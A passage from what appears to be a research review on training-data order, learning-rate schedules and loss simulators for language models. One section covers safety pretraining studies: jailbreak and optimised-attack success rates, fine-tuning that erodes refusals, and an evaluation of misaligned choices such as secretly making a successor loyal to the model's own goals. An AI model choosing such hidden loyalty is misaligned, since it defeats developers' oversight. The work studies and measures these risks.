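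Their experiments on small image classifiers are better evidence. These networks trained on randomly labelled images for 30,000 steps, then for another 120,000 steps in which three-quarters of the batches had correct labels. Narrow networks ended up clearly worse than if they had started with correct labels, but for wide networks the starting data made almost no difference. Networks that started with correct labels also saw 30,000 more steps of correctly labelled images, but this gap was the same for every width. The claim that large models are less affected by their starting data rests mainly on these networks, because the larger language models also got more training data.

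### Sorting text from easy to hard

"Curriculum learning" usually means training on easy examples before hard ones. Partway through a sorted run, the model has trained only on the easier text. If it outperforms a model trained on shuffled text at that point, the reason may be that the easier text is more useful, rather than the order.

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Beyond Random Sampling*. They trained models with 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, sorted by measures such as vocabulary diversity, length and how well the text compresses. They kept the learning rate fixed. Most of the models trained on sorted text were ahead early on, but their lead had narrowed by the end of training.

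In three cases, the sorted model reached its best score before the end of training. The researchers shuffled the text it had seen by that point and trained a new model on it. The new model did better than one trained on a random sample of all the text, so part of the sorted model's advantage came from which text it had seen. The sorted model, trained on the same text, did better still, so the order also helped.

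The comparison slightly favours the sorted model, because the researchers chose the cut-off where that model scored highest, and its highest score is partly due to chance. Taking the cut-off from a separate sorted run would avoid this bias.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues doesn't have this problem. They trained one model on text sorted by vocabulary diversity and another on the same text shuffled. Both then trained on the same 10 billion tokens of new, shuffled text. The model that had started with sorted text scored 2.6 per cent higher. The learning rate was also the same for both, so the effect of the early order had lasted for up to about 9,200 further steps. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.0 per cent in a similar test. The researchers repeated several of their other experiments but not these two, so differences between seeds may explain part of the gains.

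#### The same phases in a different order

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, studied much longer runs. They trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, using the same sequences in four orders. One order was random, and the others sorted the text by the age at which people typically learn its words, by word frequency, or by the variety of its verbs. At 1 billion parameters, they had enough compute for only the random and verb-variety orders.

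They divided the runs of the smallest model into phases, using summary statistics of the parameters as van der Wal and colleagues had done for different seeds. The runs for all four data orders went through the same phases but spent different lengths of time in each. This suggests that the order of the data affects when the phases occur but not their broad sequence. The analysis allowed only five phases, so it could have missed finer differences. The phases also describe changes in the parameters, which are not the same as changes in the model's abilities.

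The effects varied by ability. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of question beginning with a word such as "what" by about 9 percentage points on average, but not at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" by about 14 points. In the smaller models, the random order made gradients noisier and caused the output layer to deteriorate late in training, but by 410 million parameters the differences were small.

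Elgaar and Amiri then reversed the verb order for one small model, and the model lost much of its accuracy advantage. The direction of the sorting therefore mattered, but difficulty may not be the reason. Sorting also changed when the model trained on each source. For instance, the frequency order put more programming text early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more web pages late. The learning rate also fell during each run, following Pythia's standard schedule, so reversing the order changed which text the model trained on at a high learning rate.

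#### Easy first does not always help

The benefit of an easy-to-hard order also depends on the task. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, Ding and Ye (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three kinds of reasoning problem, with the same amount of training for each schedule. The mixed schedule went from easy to hard but drew half of each stage's examples at random. The figures are final accuracies.

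| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.164 |
| Synthetic mathematics problems | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| Programming | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.607 |

An easy-to-hard schedule ends with only the hardest problems, so the model may get worse at the easy ones. To estimate whether it will, Ding and Ye compare gradients. If $g_i$ is the gradient on problems of difficulty $i$ and $g_j$ the gradient on problems of difficulty $j$, they define

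$$\mathrm{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i^\top g_j}{g_i^\top g_i}$$

A value of 1 means a small step on difficulty $j$ should lower the loss on difficulty $i$ as much as a step on $i$ itself. If $g_i$ is $(2,0)$ and $g_j$ is $(1,1)$, the value is 0.5, so training on $j$ is half as effective. A negative value means training on $j$ makes the model worse at $i$.

On Sudoku, the hardest puzzles transferred strongly to the easier ones, but transfer was much weaker on the other two tasks, which fits the results in the table. The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and three tasks are too few to test it properly.

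### Data placed last gets the lowest learning rate

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, treat the learning rate as a hidden weight on each example. Their experiments include a cosine schedule, a common choice that follows half a cosine wave downwards, here from 0.003 to 0.00001. Ignoring the short warm-up, different parts of the data receive these shares of the run's total learning rate:

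| Part of the data | Constant rate | Cosine schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 10% | 19.8% |
| Middle tenth | 10% | 10.0% |
| Last tenth | 10% | 0.2% |

Under the cosine schedule, moving a text from the first tenth of training to the last tenth lowers the learning rate used on it by a factor of about 86. The model has no time to forget a text it sees last, but the updates from that text may be too small for this to matter.

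To test this, Luo and colleagues sorted 30 billion tokens of web text by an automatic quality score and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters. At a constant learning rate, putting the best text last gave a much lower loss on held-out high-quality text than shuffling did. Most of this advantage disappeared under a schedule that lowered the rate only towards the end, and under the cosine schedule shuffling gave the lower loss. When they made the decline in learning rate longer or deeper, sorting helped less.

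The average scores on standard benchmarks show a less regular pattern:

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| High, then falling near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, averaging the last checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Sorting helped most at a constant rate here too, but it also seemed to help under the cosine schedule, contrary to the loss. Differences of about half a point may just be noise. (Averaging checkpoints reduces the noise that a falling learning rate would otherwise remove.)

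The held-out text was of high quality, so putting the best text last also put the text most similar to it last. With the order reversed, the loss on the held-out text rose during training. The experiment shows that order matters at a constant learning rate, but part of the effect is probably due to recency.

#### Reversing the result by changing the schedule

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests the interaction even more directly. The researchers continued training a model with 630 million parameters on about 21 billion tokens, with a fixed share of mathematical text and the rest ordinary web text. They either saved all the mathematics for the end or introduced it earlier, mixed with web text.

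Early mixing gave the lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this stage, but saving the mathematics for the end was better when the rate was constant. The same reversal occurred with different amounts of mathematics and in a second type of model.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose mathematics makes up a tenth of the data, and the learning rate either stays at its peak or falls in a straight line to zero. Adding up the learning rate over the mathematical text, as a fraction of the peak rate times the total number of steps, gives:

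| Placement of the mathematics | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only mathematics in the last 10% of steps | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| One-fifth mathematics in the last 50% of steps | 0.100 | 0.025 |

With the falling learning rate, the mathematics gets five times as much total learning rate when it is placed earlier. With a constant rate, the total is the same for both placements, but more web text follows the mathematics in the earlier one.

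*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* analyses this trade-off in a model with a quadratic loss. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$ that only the mathematics data trains, the part of the loss left over from the starting error is multiplied by $e^{-2\lambda R}$, where $R$ is the sum of the learning rates over all mathematics updates. Gradient noise adds a second part, which later mathematics updates reduce. If the learning rate is constant, $R$ is the same for every placement that uses all the mathematics data, and putting it all at the end reduces the noise most. If the learning rate declines steeply enough, moving some of the data earlier raises $R$ enough to lower the overall loss.

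The best schedules in the experiments kept the learning rate high when the mathematics data began and lowered it only in the last 10 to 40 per cent of the period containing that data. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, late curated data helped only under a schedule with a late decline in the learning rate, and the schedule alone made little difference to benchmark scores.

A statement such as "late mathematics has more effect" is incomplete without the learning-rate schedule. The experimenter also has to decide whether a moved text keeps its original learning rate or gets the rate at its new position. The second option matches what happens when a developer simply reorders the data, but it combines the effects of order and learning rate.

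### Which designs isolate order

To attribute a difference between two models to order alone, an experimenter has to train both on the same texts in the same amounts and keep the learning rate constant throughout. If both models also finish on the same data, any remaining difference must be a lasting effect of the earlier order rather than a recency effect.

| Comparison | Same amounts of data | Constant learning rate | Same data at the end |
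|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: sorted or shuffled text, then the same new text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues: sorted or shuffled text only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Luo and colleagues: constant-rate runs | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*: constant-rate runs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elgaar and Amiri: four orders of the same sequences | Yes | No | No |
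| Constantinescu and colleagues: alternating or successive languages | Yes | No | No |
| Harwani and Zheng: different first half | No | Yes | Yes |

The arithmetic model's learning rate also declined during training, so moving its worked examples ahead of its isolated sums would have raised the learning rate used on them. A better test would train models on both orders at a constant rate, with several seeds for each order, then continue training all the models on the same shuffled arithmetic.

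#### Predictions made beforehand

None of these studies used a data attribution method to predict the result of a reordering before the altered run. The closest thing in the blur experiments is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes to the parameters would affect the network's outputs. Achille and colleagues calculated it during a run without blur, and it rose and fell with the sensitivity they had measured by blurring. However, they fitted one curve to the other afterwards rather than predicting the sensitivity in advance, and a single number per checkpoint can't show which data matters.

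Ding and Ye also used their transfer measure to choose the mixture of difficulties during training. This beat the best fixed schedule on all three tasks, with accuracies of 0.231, 0.428 and 0.619. The measure is evidently useful for choosing data, but they didn't use it to forecast how much better one order would do than another. Bergsma and colleagues' predicted re-evaluation curves rank the positions in training where a block of data could go, but they don't show the effect of individual examples.

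The gradient methods could in principle make such a forecast. Moving an example $z$ from step $s$ to step $t$ removes one use of it and adds another. For plain SGD, the estimated change in the final test loss is

$$\eta_s\, \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)^\top \Delta_{s+1} - \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)^\top \Delta_{t+1}$$

where $\Delta$ is the vector that MAGIC carries backwards through training. If removing the example at step $s$ would raise the loss by 0.003 and adding it at step $t$ would lower it by 0.001, the move should raise the loss by 0.002.

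Sorting a whole corpus changes nearly every batch, which is probably far too much for a linear estimate to handle. A small swap would be a fairer test. Researchers could exchange 128 blocks from the start of a pass with 128 from its end, altering as many blocks as each removal did, and compare the predicted change in loss with the measured one. The 100-step windows in which MAGIC predicted removals well already used a constant learning rate.

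## Changing when safety data enters pretraining

Developers who add text to pretraining to make a model safer have to choose when to start. In three studies from 2026, researchers compared different starting points by training whole language models. In each study, the models that got this text early kept getting it until the end of pretraining. The results therefore show whether starting early makes a difference, but not whether the effect would last if the text were added only early in pretraining.

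### Starting after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training

Sam and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They reused the safety data from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages to explain why their content is dangerous, and to turn the worst pages into harmful requests followed by refusals. Harmful pages also had a special tag inserted at about one token position in 20, so that a model would learn to predict the tag in harmful text. Each model trained only on text rated as safe before its starting point, and one further model trained on safe text throughout.

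The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. They tested each model right after pretraining, after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example requests and answers, including some refusals), and after another round of fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this can weaken a model's refusals.

They also generated the answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones. SafeBeam develops ten candidate answers at once and discards the half that, according to the model, are most likely to be followed by the harmful-content tag. The table shows which starting points gave the safest models.

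| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 20% | 0% |
| Attacks optimised against each model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The attack success rates appear only in charts, whose scales end at 35 per cent for the models straight after pretraining, 6 per cent after instruction tuning, and 60 per cent after training on mathematics problems. A single pass over these harmless problems therefore seems to have undone much of the protection in at least some of the models.

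Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge before it trains on safety data, and that safety data at the very start may teach only shallow rules. They also suggest that SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, which a model that starts at 0 per cent has the whole run to learn. In support of this, a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations separated safe from harmful text best when the tagged data had been there from the start. Both explanations are hypotheses, and the results under optimised attacks don't fit the second, because SafeBeam worked better against those attacks with a later start.

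### Timing and dose move together

A later start also means a smaller dose of safety data, because fewer tokens remain for the mixture that contains it. A larger dose did not always make the model safer, since with SafeBeam the earliest start did best in three of the four tests but not against the optimised attacks.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the dose of safety data differs. More safety data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests to them that timing matters as well as quantity. But dose could also produce that pattern if there is a best amount of safety data and the model that started at 0 per cent got more than that. A late start also gives the model more purely safe text beforehand, which might help in itself.

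The simplest matched-dose arm would use the safety mixture for the first 40 per cent of training and safe text after that. This model would get the same 240 billion tokens of the mixture, at the same concentration, as the model that starts at 60 per cent. But it would then train on 360 billion tokens without safety data before its first test, while the other model would be tested as soon as its mixture ended. A better design would put the mixture between 0 and 30 per cent in one model, 30 and 60 per cent in another, and 60 and 90 per cent in a third, and finish all three on the same safe text. A fourth model with the mixture in all three windows would show the effect of dose. The learning rate would have to stay constant up to the 90 per cent mark, for the same reason as in the reordering experiments.

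Each arm would also need several pretraining runs. The published charts show a standard deviation over five seeds, but these are five samples of answers from the same model. SafeBeam always gives the same answer, so its results have no spread. The charts for the activation classifier mention five training runs, but these are apparently runs of the classifier's own training. The reported spread therefore doesn't measure how much two models pretrained with the same starting point would differ. Each pretraining run took 32 H100 GPUs six to seven days, so three seeds of the four-arm design would take roughly 55,000 to 65,000 GPU-hours.

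### A little late data against ten times as much throughout

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI behaviour affects a model's own behaviour. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them, which meant training on a further 50 billion tokens of better data with a renewed learning rate. They added synthetic articles, papers and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one set and badly in the other.

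The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The researchers measured how often a model chose the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. The table covers the 2,671 questions that they had written the synthetic text around.

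| Synthetic text | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good behaviour, an extra 1 billion tokens at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
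| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad behaviour, an extra 1 billion tokens at the end | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, later text had the larger effect in both directions, even though there was far less of it. After post-training, the model with good examples throughout did slightly better than the one that got them at the very end. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the two were nearly equal, at 9.3 and 9.4 per cent. The other 1,503 questions, which had no matching synthetic text, showed a similar pattern.

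This is a strong practical result, since a developer can add half a billion tokens to a finished model without repeating pretraining. As a test of timing, it has the same weakness as the previous study, because the early start also came with eleven times as much synthetic text. The two late placements used the same amount, and the midtraining model did clearly worse after post-training. The learning rate fell from the same peak to zero in both stages, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. But synthetic text made up only about 1 per cent of midtraining, compared with half of the final billion tokens.

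Chance may also have affected the results. Tice and colleagues only had the budget for one seed per condition, and their standard errors reflect variation in prompt wording. Oddly, the model with bad examples throughout ended up less misaligned after post-training than the model with no synthetic text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. But that model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while the share of bad examples stayed the same, and they have no explanation for that.

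### The same reflections throughout or only at the end

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closer to matching the dose. They inserted short first-person comments, called reflections, into about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. Each reflection responds to the preceding text in light of a constitution, a list of 35 principles. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining. Another trained on the same reflections only in the final stage, while the learning rate fell to zero. All the models then had the same post-training.

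The model with reflections throughout followed the constitution better than the model with late reflections and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. The table shows the differences in percentage points at two scales.

| Measure | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions on the constitution | 7 | 14 |
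| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | 4 | 19 |

At both scales, however, the model with late reflections was as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) as the model with reflections throughout, or slightly more so. A third model, which trained on the reflections throughout and then again at the end, kept the better values and was more resistant than the model with reflections throughout alone.

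So for values, the placement of safety text seems to matter even when the amount is the same. But the two models also differed in other ways. The late model's reflections came at about half the average learning rate of the other model's. The annotated documents also appeared a second time in the late model's training, as context for the reflections, and its final stage took 72,895 steps instead of about 25,400. The other model's reflections continued to the end of training, so its advantage could come from spreading them out rather than from starting early.

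The advantage was very small at the end of pretraining, when the model with reflections throughout answered 52.1 per cent of the constitution questions correctly and a model without any reflections answered 49.3 per cent. That difference could easily be chance. After post-training the scores were 66.7 and 55.2 per cent. (The prompts also changed, but in the same way for both models.) Testing only the pretrained models would have suggested that the reflections hardly mattered. On the dilemmas, the lead of the model with reflections also depended on post-training with answers written in the same first-person voice. It was mostly absent when post-training used the original answers to the same prompts.

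Minder and colleagues state that their confidence intervals leave out variation between training seeds. Adding seeds and testing the three windows described above would take less compute with their smaller model. Its learning rate is constant between a short warm-up and the last tenth of training. The researchers could keep only the reflections that fall in one window. Nine runs at 790 GPU-hours each would take about 7,100 GPU-hours. The experiment could test adherence to the constitution, but probably not the effect on dilemmas, which was small at that scale.

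### Whether early data lasts better through fine-tuning

All three studies give some support to an early start, but on different measures.

| Study | Later training | What lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | School mathematics | Best with a start at 20% under ordinary sampling, 0% with SafeBeam |
| Tice and colleagues | Standard post-training | Slightly better with data throughout than with a tenth as much at the end |
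| Minder and colleagues | Chemistry, after post-training | Better values with data throughout; no clear advantage on jailbreaks |

Post-training raised the rate of misaligned choices by 4 points in Tice and colleagues' model that saw good examples throughout pretraining, and by 14 points in the one that saw them at the very end. The first model saw eleven times as much of this data, so its smaller increase may not mean that early exposure improves retention. Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions left the rates roughly unchanged, whatever the pretraining data had been. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice made models broadly misaligned, including the one that saw good examples throughout.

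In the chemistry experiment, Minder and colleagues found that every model's values got worse. The models with early reflections stayed ahead, but they had also been ahead beforehand, so this doesn't show that they lost less. Compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from post-training brought the rate back to about 2 per cent for every model, so the timing of the original data looks less important for refusals.

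The best evidence that early data lasts better is still the music experiment described near the start, which held the amount of data fixed but didn't involve safety. In *Hubble*, however, models forgot invented texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. A safety habit learned early could last better, like the music data, or be forgotten, like the invented texts.

### Which examples caused the effect

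Even a clear effect of timing would not show which examples caused it. At each starting point, Sam and colleagues introduced rewritten pages and refusals together, along with tags in the runs that used them. If starting at 20 per cent is best, the reason could be any of these, or a small part of one.

Minder and colleagues narrowed down which kind of text mattered by varying the reflections in their smaller model. On the constitution questions, training with third-person reflections gave results close to training with none. Annotating only harmful or only harmless documents also weakened the effect. These changes applied to the whole run, so they don't show when the text was needed.

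The same team also traced one behaviour, citing articles of the constitution in answers, to pretraining. For each of five articles, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited it. The model with reflections throughout pretraining still cited the missing article, on average 21 per cent as often as before, while the model without reflections never did. The remaining citations must come from the reflections in pretraining, although the test can't show which reflections, or which part of the run, they come from.

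A checkpoint restart could combine the two kinds of test. Researchers could restart the model trained on safe text from its 60 per cent checkpoint and train three branches, one with all the safety data, one without the refusals, and one without the rewritten pages. Neutral text would replace whatever was removed. Each branch would take 40 per cent of a full training run. If only the branch without refusals lost its protection, the refusals would be the cause of that protection at that stage, and a gradient method could then look for the refusals that mattered most.

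## Simulators that predict a run under a different curriculum

Testing when to start adding safety data takes a full pretraining run for each starting point. A training-run simulator would let researchers compare starting points with far less compute. This small model learns from the records of earlier runs to predict the loss at every step of a run with a new curriculum. In some settings, published simulators predict the loss well when familiar data is reshuffled. Researchers have hardly tested them on deliberate changes of order, and the few related results are mixed.

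### A multiplier and an offset for each example

In *Simfluence*, Guu and colleagues make these predictions from the curriculum and the loss on one test example before training. Their model calculates each loss from the previous one:

$$L_t = \alpha(c_t)\, L_{t-1} + \beta(c_t), \qquad \alpha(c_t) = \sum_{i \in c_t} A_i, \quad \beta(c_t) = \sum_{i \in c_t} B_i$$

Here $c_t$ is the batch at step $t$. Each training example $i$ has two fixed coefficients, $A_i$ and $B_i$. The sum of $A_i$ over the batch is the batch's multiplier $\alpha$, and the sum of $B_i$ is its offset $\beta$.

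Suppose each batch holds one example and the loss starts at 100. Example P halves the loss, and example Q subtracts 10.

| Order | Loss after the first example | Loss after the second |
|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | 50 | 40 |
| Q, then P | 90 | 45 |

The final loss depends on the order of the two examples. If both examples halved the loss, it would fall from 100 to 50 and then to 25 in either order, so the second example would lower it by less than the first. Multipliers can therefore represent redundancy, where an example lowers the loss by less because a similar one came before it.

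Early effects also fade, because each later batch multiplies any existing difference in loss by its own $\alpha$. If each $\alpha$ is 0.98, 13 per cent of the difference is left after 100 steps. Curvature shrank the gap between two runs in the one-parameter case in much the same way.

Guu and colleagues fit the coefficients with ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large coefficients. With one example per batch and no penalty, two observations of an example are enough to determine its $A$ and $B$. If training on the example took the test loss from 4 to 3 once and left it unchanged at 2 another time, then $4A + B = 3$ and $2A + B = 2$, so $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1$.

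Because the simulator adds up the coefficients of the examples in a batch, removing an example without replacing it distorts the prediction. In a batch of four that leaves the loss roughly unchanged, the values of $A_i$ add up to about 1. If a researcher deletes one example, $\alpha$ falls to about 0.75, and the simulator wrongly predicts a large fall in loss. The altered curriculum therefore has to keep every batch full.

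The method also needs many training runs. Each test example has its own simulator, with two coefficients for every training example. Without the penalty, the regression needs at least as many recorded steps as coefficients. The arithmetic model trained on about 5.9 million blocks of text in batches of 64, so a simulator for one test problem would have 11.7 million coefficients. Recording that many steps would take 128 complete runs.

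### TracIn as a simulator with offsets only

If every multiplier equals 1, the loss changes only by the offsets, and the simulator reduces to TracIn. With one example per batch and no penalty, the best-fitting offset for an example is the average change in test loss at the steps that used it. The original version of TracIn adds up the same changes, so its score equals that offset apart from sign and scale. The checkpoint version estimates the changes from gradients instead of measuring them. Guu and colleagues show that the classical influence function also gives offsets, derived from a hypothetical extra step at the end of training.

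With offsets alone, the predicted final loss is the starting loss plus the sum of all the offsets. The prediction is therefore the same for every order of the same data. Adding up TracIn's scores can't predict the effect of reordering a run, however accurate the scores are.

### Accuracy on held-out runs

Guu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with about 3 billion parameters, 32 times in each setting. They fitted the coefficients on 20 runs, used two more to choose the penalty strength, and tested the predictions on the other 10. For RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and COPA (choosing the more plausible continuation), each run drew 64 examples from a pool of 100 and passed through them four times, taking 64 steps in total. For Winogrande (working out whom a pronoun refers to), each run drew 1,024 examples from 1,536.

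The final-step correlation below measures how closely the predicted order of the test examples by final loss matches the true order. "Partial" means the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters.

| Task, model and training | Simulator | Mean squared error | Final-step correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, T0, partial | TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 3.32 | 0.04 |
| RTE, T0, partial | Offsets only | 3.10 | 0.54 |
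| RTE, T0, partial | Multipliers and offsets | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| RTE, T0, full | Multipliers and offsets | 6.71 | 0.81 |
| RTE, T5, full | Multipliers and offsets | 2.29 | 0.40 |
| COPA, T5, full | Multipliers and offsets | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Winogrande, T5, full | Multipliers and offsets | 0.91 | 0.38 |

The simulators in the first two rows both use only offsets, but TracIn estimates them from gradients and the other simulator fits them to measured losses. TracIn failed even though Guu and colleagues rescaled its curves to fit the true losses as closely as possible, which gave it an unfair advantage. Running it at every step instead of at 10 checkpoints didn't help, so they attribute the failure to the gradient estimates. Adding multipliers improved the predictions further.

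The results were much weaker for fully trained T5, and the researchers could not explain why. On COPA with T5, a simulator with only multipliers had a correlation of 0.67, higher than the full simulator's 0.57.

### Coefficients computed from the text

A Simfluence simulator has no coefficients for a text that was absent from the earlier runs. GPTfluence, the method for which Chai and colleagues collected GPTDynamics, calculates the coefficients from the texts themselves. A pretrained encoder turns the training example into a vector $h_i$ and the test example into a vector $h'$. The multiplier coefficient is then

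$$A_i = (W^\top h_i) \cdot (U^\top h')$$

where $W$ and $U$ are matrices that the simulator learns. A second pair of matrices gives the offset coefficient. One simulator can therefore cover many test examples, including new ones.

GPTfluence can also base each prediction on the losses from several past steps instead of one, but this made little difference. Using ten past steps raised the final-step correlation on RTE from 0.75 to 0.79 and didn't help on WebNLG, a task of describing structured data in words. The main results use one past step.

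The table gives final-step correlations for Pythia models, averaged over five tasks. Instruction tuning trained the model on a mixture of tasks with written instructions.

| Pythia model and training | Simfluence | GPTfluence |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, instruction tuning | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 1 billion, instruction tuning | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 2.8 billion, instruction tuning | 0.88 | 0.98 |
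| 410 million, one task at a time | 0.931 | 0.933 |

For the largest model, Chai and colleagues again trained only a small set of added parameters. The near-tie in the last row may partly be due to how little the training could change them. On four of the five tasks, the learning rate started at 0.0000005 and declined over 96 steps, so AdamW could move a parameter by only about 0.00002 in total. The order of the test losses may therefore have hardly changed during training.

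GPTfluence is also fast, taking about 0.2 seconds per test example compared with 153 for TracIn. It can predict measures of text quality as well as loss. For the arithmetic model, a similar simulator might predict the probability of a correct answer, which is closer to arithmetic ability than loss is.

### How hard the tests were

In both studies, the held-out runs were new random draws and shuffles from the same pool. Two random sets of 64 examples from a pool of 100 have about 41 in common. Shuffling also spreads each kind of example fairly evenly across the run. The tests therefore don't show whether a simulator could predict a run in which all the easy examples come first.

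A simple rule might do well on such tests. For each test example, it would predict the average loss curve from the fitting runs, whatever the new curriculum was. Neither study reports this baseline.

Chai and colleagues' own tests on new data suggest that it could be hard to beat. They withheld training examples, test examples or both from the simulator, with these final-step correlations:

| New to the simulator | RTE alone | WebNLG alone | RTE, instruction tuning | WebNLG, instruction tuning |
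|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.08 | 0.36 |
| Test examples | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Both | −0.05 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.07 |

When the models trained on one task at a time, the simulator ranked familiar test examples very well, even though all the training text was new to it. Its ranking of new test examples was close to chance. So a high correlation seems to depend mainly on earlier records of the same test examples, and much less on the effect of the training data. Chai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPTfluence can generalise to unseen data.

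They also flipped 40 per cent of the labels in a set of film reviews and used the coefficients to look for the wrong ones. Ranking the examples by their multiplier coefficients found the flipped labels about as often as random checking did. Even so, correcting the highest-ranked examples gave a better classifier than correcting random ones.

A better test would be to fit a simulator to shuffled runs, record its predictions for several sorted orders of the same examples, and then train on those orders. As with removals, the simulator should be scored on how closely its predicted differences from a control, here a shuffled run, match the measured ones. At 64 steps per run, this would require little training beyond the 32 runs Guu and colleagues had carried out. Elgaar and Amiri's pretraining runs, which presented the same sequences in four orders, could provide a larger test.

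### What fixed coefficients leave out

An example keeps the same coefficients throughout a simulated run, so if the simulator uses only offsets, the example's effect never changes sign. Adding a multiplier lets the sign depend on the current loss. The example with $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1$ always moves the loss towards 2, so it lowers a loss of 4 to 3 but raises a loss of 1 to 1.5.

This covers only a change of sign at one fixed level of loss. In the toy network of animals and plants, training on the dog at first helped the network learn the sparrow, then hindered it, and presumably stopped having an effect once the network had learned both. No single pair of coefficients fits all three stages. *Dynamic Influence Tracker* (2025) likewise found only weak correlations between the influence rankings of early and late training.

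The simulator also represents the model's state only by its loss on the test example. Guu and colleagues describe a model that learns from one text that Paris is in France and from a later one that France is in Europe. Together the texts might teach it that Paris is in Europe, although neither would alone. But the first text might not change the loss on that fact, in which case the simulator would treat the second text as if the first had never appeared.

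The two small models, one pretrained on code and the other on web text, are a similar case. If they had started arithmetic training with the same loss on a test problem, a simulator of this kind would have predicted identical curves for both. In fact, the model pretrained on code went on to solve far more problems.

The learning rate is missing too, as Guu and colleagues acknowledge. In GPTDynamics, the learning rate fell linearly to zero in every run. Shuffling placed each example at many different points, so the simulator's coefficients reflect an average learning rate of about half the peak. In the last tenth of a run, the average is 5 per cent of the peak. If an example's effect is proportional to the learning rate, the simulator will overstate the effect of an example moved to that last tenth by about tenfold.

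The learning rate schedule could reverse a prediction about when data should appear in training. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, saving the mathematics for the end gave the lower loss at a constant learning rate but the higher loss when the rate declined. A simulator that doesn't take the learning rate as an input has to make the same prediction in both cases.

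### Formulas based on the learning rate

Another line of work predicts pretraining loss from the learning-rate schedule alone. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, propose a formula that can be written as

$$L(t) = L_\infty + a\,S(t)^{-p} - b\sum_{k=1}^{t} (\eta_{k-1} - \eta_k)\left[1 - \left(1 + c\,\eta_k^{-q}\, S_k(t)\right)^{-r}\right]$$

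Here $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, $S(t)$ is the sum of all learning rates up to step $t$, and $S_k(t)$ is the sum from step $k$ to step $t$. The other letters are seven constants fitted to data. The first two terms describe a loss that falls more and more slowly as $S(t)$ grows. The last term lowers the loss further after each reduction in the learning rate, and this effect builds up gradually.

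In one run, the researchers cut the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00009. They compared it with a run that kept the higher rate, at the point where both had the same total learning rate. According to their fitted curve, the loss fell further in the run with the cut, by about 0.05 after 100 steps and 0.08 after 3,000.

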